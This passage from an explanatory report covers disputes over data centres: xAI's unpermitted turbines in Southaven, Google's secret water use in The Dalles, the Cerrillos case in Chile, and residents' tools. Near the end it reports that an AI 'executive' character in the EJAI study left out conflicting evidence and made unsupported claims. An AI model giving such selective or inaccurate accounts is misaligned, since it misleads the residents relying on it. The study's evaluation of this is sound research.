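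The estimate covers the permanent 41-turbine plant, which has a permit, while the lawsuit is about the unpermitted temporary turbines. The harm that Cork and Dominici modelled would therefore still occur even if the NAACP won on every point. The permanent plant should pollute less per unit of power, but it will have nearly two and a half times the capacity of the 27 turbines in the original complaint.

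### The case for the company

xAI's legal case is that it asked the regulator first, in writing, and did what it was told. The regulator still maintains that the turbines comply with state rules. In a brief to the Fifth Circuit, which Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) describes, the company argues that monitoring data and expert modelling show that the turbines have not pushed the air over federal limits and will not. It adds that it has already removed nearly a dozen of them and that a state order fixes the date by which each of the others must go. It also says that it regularly rearranges its operations to reduce noise for people nearby.

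This defence is limited because a plant can stay within the air standards and still need a permit. The permit process is meant to determine, before construction, whether a plant would put those standards at risk, and to require good controls even if it would not.

State officials strongly support xAI. Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines* reports the state's argument that the lawsuit threatens its ability to regulate its own environment. This concern is serious because a company that cannot rely on its regulator's written answer has no easy way to know what the law requires. But Mississippi adopted the federal definitions when it wrote its rules, and Judge Brown read the same rules differently. Governor Tate Reeves urged the court in a letter to protect "vital state and national interests", according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon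 Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). He has also pointed to the jobs and to the $20 billion that xAI is investing.

Local people probably gain much less than the $20 billion figure suggests, because most of the money in a data centre goes on chips and other equipment from elsewhere, and Bahar and Wright measured only small job gains. Mississippi also exempts certified data centres from some state taxes. Memphis has linked benefit to burden more directly. Its council set aside a quarter of the city's property tax from xAI for neighbourhoods within five miles of the site, including Boxtown. Southaven's turbines also pollute the nearest part of Memphis, which is just over the state line and gets none of Mississippi's tax revenue. The Tennessee state representative Justin Pearson held a town hall there about the health estimate, but Tennessee officials have no vote on a Mississippi permit.

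xAI's most unusual argument is that its chatbot, Grok, is important to national security. The company told the Fifth Circuit that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations". According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026), a Defense Department declaration described Grok as one of four proprietary models able to support national security work, and one of three suitable for the most important work on classified networks. xAI says that if Southaven lost power, Grok would largely stop working, the company would lose billions of dollars, and services from Anthropic and Google would also suffer.

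A judge has good reason to weigh these consequences before ordering a sudden shutdown, particularly during a war, but they don't affect whether xAI needed a permit. The declaration also partly weakens the case against a shutdown, since the military apparently has two other models that can do the most sensitive work, although switching would take time. A court could instead order xAI to fit catalytic controls to the larger turbines or to run fewer of them.

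xAI created much of this dependence itself. It more than doubled the number of turbines after the NAACP sued, and every one it added made a shutdown more expensive. If courts give that cost enough weight, a company in a hurry has a reason to build first and argue later.

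## Local disputes over water and secrecy

Campaigners could count xAI's turbines at Southaven from a plane, but water reaches a data centre through a buried pipe, so neighbours learn how much a site uses only if the company, the water utility or a court releases the figure. Disputes over two Google sites, in The Dalles, Oregon, and in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, help show whether residents can find out in time to influence the decision.

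### How water cools computers

In evaporative cooling, air or liquid carries heat from the chips to water, which pumps send to a cooling tower. Fans blow outside air through the falling water. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest so it can be used again. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains some water and replaces it. A site therefore takes in more water than it consumes. Google took 355 million gallons from The Dalles in 2021 (a US gallon is 3.8 litres), and its *Data Center Water Profile* (2023) puts consumption that year at 275 million.

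Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a cooling tower that relied on evaporation alone would use about 1.5 litres for every kWh of computing. Air-cooled chillers, which work like household air conditioners, evaporate no water but need electricity for their compressors. If they added 0.2 kWh for each kWh of computing, then at the rates for Olmo 3's Texas grid, switching to them would save about 1.5 litres at the site, use about 0.26 litres at power plants and emit another 66 grams of carbon dioxide. The actual increase in electricity use depends on the climate and the design.

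Power plants account for most of the water use attributed to data centres in national estimates. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts direct consumption by US data centres at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, and cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons in 2023 for generating their electricity. The latter is about 4.5 litres per kWh, more than three times the Texas rate, probably because it includes evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Even at the higher rate, the chillers in the example would save more water than is used to generate their electricity.

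Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, in which the liquid stays in sealed pipes. Oracle (2026) says each of four buildings at Project Jupiter, a planned campus in New Mexico, needs about 2.5 million gallons once and at most 1,000 gallons a year after that. The heat still has to leave the building, so a closed loop saves water only if air, rather than evaporating water, cools the loop. Residents can find out which is used by asking what cooling equipment is on the roof.

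### The Dalles: a city sues to keep a figure secret

The Dalles is a town of about 16,200 people in a dry stretch of the Columbia River valley. Google arrived under the name Design and opened its first data centre there in the mid-2000s, according to Fortune's *Is Google a bad neighbor?*. In 2021 Google announced two more buildings on the site of a closed aluminium smelter. It offered the city $28.5 million of wells, tanks and pumps, along with groundwater rights from the smelter land, in return for a guaranteed supply of city water. A related agreement gave Google large property tax cuts for 15 years.

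That September, Google barred city officials in The Dalles from disclosing how much water its new buildings would use, according to Parks (2021, *Residents seek more transparency from Google in water deal with The Dalles*). The city councillors who had to vote on the deal learned the volume only in October (*Big tech data centers spark worry over scarce Western water*, 2021). Google had also paid for the three studies that city staff used to show councillors that the water system needed to grow.

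Meanwhile Mike Rogoway, a reporter at The Oregonian, asked the city how much water Google was using. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon's city of The Dalles*, the city refused to say, calling the figure a trade secret, and when the county's district attorney ordered it to release the records, it sued Rogoway and the newspaper to avoid doing so. The council approved the deal on 8 November 2021, while that suit was under way. Residents could speak at public meetings, but they did not know how much water Google used or how much more it wanted.

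The city gave up its case 13 months after it sued. Rogoway (2022) reports in *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* that Google had paid more than $100,000 towards the city's case and would also cover the $53,000 the city owed the newspaper's lawyers. The records showed that Google's water use had nearly tripled in five years. The table adds later figures from city data.

| Year | Google's use (million gallons) | Share of the city's water |
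|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 | 12% |
| 2021 | 355 | 29% |
| 2024 | 434 | about a third |
| 2025 | 550 | – |

### Why companies want secrecy

A non-disclosure agreement stops officials from telling the people who elected them what a company has proposed. Companies like these agreements because they often compare several towns at once, and because landowners raise their prices when they know a rich buyer is interested. A company can also hide its interest by buying land or applying for permits through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, as Google did with Design LLC in Oregon and Inversiones y Servicios Dataluna in Chile. Land prices are a reasonable argument for secrecy until the company owns the site, but by 2021 Google had owned the smelter land for five years.

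The mayor of The Dalles said Google wanted the water figures kept secret because it feared competitors would learn how it cooled its servers. The district attorney rejected this trade-secret claim because the figures showed "just the amount" of water, according to Public Seminar. In 2026, Google's Ben Townsend told the public broadcaster OPB that the aim had been to protect the physical security of critical sites (Ehrlich, 2026, *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*).

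A rival could use the water figure to estimate the size of the site, since 275 million gallons at 1.5 litres per kWh corresponds to about 80 megawatts of computing running all year. But rivals can also estimate the size from buildings and power lines, and the figure reveals little about the equipment inside. Deschutes River Alliance's *The Dalles sues to keep Google’s water use a secret* points out that other Oregon cities already published the water use of Intel's chip factories and Apple's data centres. After the settlement, Google stopped claiming site-level water figures as a trade secret at any of its US data centres, which suggests that secrecy had never been essential.

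### The water bill in The Dalles now

Google's water use in The Dalles rose by 55 per cent between 2021 and 2025, although the figures became public. The dispute is now about who pays for the water system. The city plans about $259 million of work over 20 years and expects a typical household's monthly bill to rise from about $55 to $152 by 2044 (Columbia Community Connection, *The Dalles faces a $259 million water rebuild*, 2026). OPB first reported that rates would rise by 7 per cent by 2036, then corrected the figure to 99 per cent (Ehrlich, *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*, 2026).

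City officials say much of the work would be necessary even without Google. The treatment plant is about 75 years old and needs replacing, and some main pipes are nearly 80. The system lost 17.5 per cent of its water in 2024, roughly 230 million gallons, which is more than half of what Google used. But the city also expects commercial and industrial demand to grow from 2.6 to 5.7 million gallons a day by 2044, while household demand barely changes, so industry accounts for most of the need to enlarge the plant.

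Data-centre revenue should provide about $3 million a year for the water system, just under a quarter of the planned cost. Columbia Community Connection also reports that Google would pay the city more than $1 million a year for water if its use reached 1.4 billion gallons. If the bill were close to $1 million, Google would pay about 70 cents per thousand gallons, compared with nearly $7 for the typical household. Google's rate could be much higher, since the report gives only a minimum for its bill. The comparison is also inexact because household bills usually include fixed charges. Residents would need Google's actual rate to judge whether the split is fair.

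Google says the deal left the city with more than 100 million gallons a year beyond what the expansion needs. Outsiders could not check this in 2022 because the city had not disclosed the volume that the agreement guaranteed Google. OPB learned in January 2026, when a retired official complained about its coverage, that the city had received only part of the smelter's groundwater rights.

The city also wants to triple the size of its reservoir, which takes water from the Dog River, a small stream on Mount Hood. Officials deny that the expansion is for Google, and their plans for a bigger reservoir go back to 1991. Yet in 2020 they told the US Forest Service that the existing one would be enough for at least ten years. A bill in Congress would give the city 150 acres of national forest around the reservoir. The House has passed it, and in late May it was in a Senate committee. The transfer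 would remove the need for a federal environmental review, in which opponents could object to the expansion. During an earlier review, the Confederated Tribes of Warm Springs objected that the city was leaving the upper river dry and harming fish.

### Cerrillos: a public file and a late request

In Chile, residents could find the project's planned water use but had difficulty taking part in its review. The government puts the documents of projects under environmental review online, though the applicant was listed as Dataluna. According to the judgment of the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the Santiago environmental court that heard the case, the review of the $200 million project began on 19 July 2019. A month later, residents asked for formal public participation. The authorities refused because the request was late, and approved the project on 24 February 2020.

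Campaigners put the planned use at 169 litres a second, according to a report on Dailymotion. Pumping at that rate all year would take about 1.4 billion gallons, two and a half times what Google used in The Dalles in 2025. That is roughly 180 litres a day for each of Cerrillos's approximately 80,000 residents, about what a person uses at home. The permit allowed more than 14 times as much water as Google's first Chilean data centre had, according to TIME. The wells would have drawn on the Santiago Central Aquifer, where the residents said the state already restricted pumping. Chile had also been in drought for more than a decade. The share of the aquifer's safe yield that the wells would take was in dispute, because the environmental agency said its modelling ruled out significant harm.

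Residents formed a group called Mosacat, which got a question about the project into a non-binding local referendum. Fourteen residents and the municipality then went to court. The parties asked the court to suspend the case for 90 days around the time of a hearing set for December 2021. On 16 February 2022, Dataluna applied to replace the water-cooled towers with air-cooled equipment. The timing suggests that the lawsuit prompted the change. The municipality and 13 of the residents then withdrew from the case because the project would no longer use groundwater.

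Claudia Fuentes Lizama continued the case alone. The company argued that she had moved to another district and had no stake in the outcome. On 26 February 2024 the court partly upheld her claim. According to Climate Case Chart, it found that the agency's consent to the new cooling system did not fix the flaws in the original review, which had not adequately ruled out harm to the aquifer. The court ordered the agency to redo the water assessment, accounting for climate change under the worst conditions.

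That September, Google said it would abandon the 2020 permit and start again with an air-cooled design, according to Knobloch's *Potential environmental impact*. Residents had already won the main concession by then, but the ruling mattered because the old permit still allowed water cooling. The new design uses more electricity, and the people near the power plants that supply it had no part in the case.

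### How much of this is AI

Both projects began as general cloud sites. Google's Oregon data centres ran search, email and maps long before chatbots, and the Chilean judgment describes Cerrillos as a data storage centre. TIME describes Cerrillos as part of a worldwide push to build AI infrastructure, but Google never built the 2020 design, so AI has added nothing to the site's water use.

In The Dalles, 56 per cent of the growth between 2012 and 2025 had happened by 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. AI may explain much of the later growth, though Google was already using AI in search and advertising before ChatGPT. Google says its Oregon sites deliver "AI-powered technologies" such as Maps and YouTube, but does not say how much of the work is AI. Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira (2026), in *Understanding Oregon’s Data Center Industry*, treat AI as a new phase of demand in a much older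 industry. Google could settle the question by publishing the split between AI and other work at each site.

### Small beside farming

Data centres use very little water nationally compared with farms, as the industry's defenders say. American farmers withdraw more than 100 billion gallons a day for irrigation, so in about four hours they withdraw as much as data centres use directly in a year. Including the water used to generate the data centres' electricity raises this to a little over two days of irrigation.

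But the national figure is a poor guide to water use in a particular town. In Oregon, data centres used 1.76 per cent of Hillsboro's water in 2025, according to the City of Hillsboro (2026), while Google uses about a third of the water in The Dalles. Farmers mostly use untreated water, but data centres get 97 per cent of theirs from municipal systems, which must build enough treatment plants and pipes to meet demand in the hottest week of summer. Water Foundation also reports that two thirds of data-centre construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress.

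Google's water use is better compared with that of whoever would otherwise use the same water. The smelter had rights to 3.88 million gallons a day, about two and a half times Google's use in 2025, so the data centres put less strain on the supply than the smelter did. But groundwater levels stabilised after the smelter closed, and residents had reason to hope they would stay stable. Google chose a more flattering comparison, equating its use in The Dalles with that of 1.8 golf courses in the American Southwest. Rogoway found that the town's own nine-hole course uses 20 million gallons a year, about an eighteenth of Google's total in 2021.

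### What communities can do

Local governments can pause approvals while they write rules. In North Carolina in 2026, Orange County adopted a one-year pause and Durham County a nine-month one. Raleigh's council voted 7–1 on 6 October for a six-month pause on certain large sites, and Charlotte extended its pause to as late as October 2027. Dozens of American cities and counties had passed similar measures by early 2026. It is too early to tell whether the North Carolina pauses will produce better rules.

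There is better evidence that opposition can stop projects. Water Foundation reports that local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 projects worth $41 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Those projects are under 1 per cent of the nearly 3,000 in development, and a developer who loses in one town can try another, as happened in South Carolina's ACE Basin.

Public hearings work only if people hear about a project early and have the figures. The National Wildlife Federation's *The AI Data Center Boom Is an Environmental Justice Crisis* describes how residents of Tucker County, West Virginia, learned of a 1,600-megawatt gas plant from a permit notice in the local paper. In Brazoria County, Texas, officials unanimously refused tax breaks for a $3 billion data centre after residents raised concerns.

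Benefit agreements can be worth substantial money to a community. In The Dalles, Google built the promised water works and gave the city an underground system that stores treated water from the wet season for summer use. The weakness of these agreements is what the community gives up in return. In New Mexico, the developers of Project Jupiter have pledged $360 million for schools and infrastructure, $50 million for the water utility and $12 million a year for the county, according to WNYC's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*. In exchange, they avoid property taxes that would total billions of dollars. A county can judge such an offer only if it knows how long the payments last and what the taxes would have been.

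Companies also made their own pledges in 2026. *Google vows $500M for local water projects amid data center push* (Willson, 2026) reports that in June Google promised $500 million for local water projects and said that by 2030 it would replenish more water than its data centres consume for cooling. Google published further commitments in November in *Google's water stewardship commitments for local communities* (Koley and Townsend, 2026). A worldwide total can hide a local shortage, because water restored in one river basin does not help another. Even in Oregon, where Google has planted trees in burned areas and rebuilt a canal, the useful measure would be how much more water the Dog River carries in August.

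### An AI tool for preparing residents

Residents who get the documents still have to make sense of them. In *EJAI*, a November study from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) tested software that puts official figures beside residents' testimony. A user picks a county on a map and sees its environmental and economic indicators, known data centres and quotes from public comments. A chatbot answers questions with citations and says when the evidence is missing. Two AI characters, an environmental advocate and a corporate executive, can debate the same material.

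Across 21 test questions, the documents supported 98 per cent of the chatbot's factual claims, or 91 per cent according to a stricter AI judge. The chatbot acknowledged missing evidence in 32 of 33 cases. The characters were less reliable. The executive character left out evidence that conflicted with its role and made most of the unsupported claims, including one that data centres use recycled water for cooling.

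Fifteen non-expert volunteers then prepared for an imaginary town hall. Each spent eight minutes with a map and documents, eight with an ordinary chatbot added and eight with the full system. The researchers counted 21 instances of people checking claims with the full system, 12 with the chatbot and 5 with only the map and documents. But people drew on local testimony less with the full system, 47 times compared with 71 and 74 for the other two. Some also trusted the map's figures because they looked official. The study was small and its participants were playing residents, so it cannot show that the tool would change a real decision.

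The collection had more corporate reports (77) than public comments (44), and two participants worried that people who speak little English were missing from the testimony. Participants also wanted to know how much water a particular site would use. The software can show that the figure is missing, which gives them a question to ask officials, but they cannot learn the figure until someone releases it.
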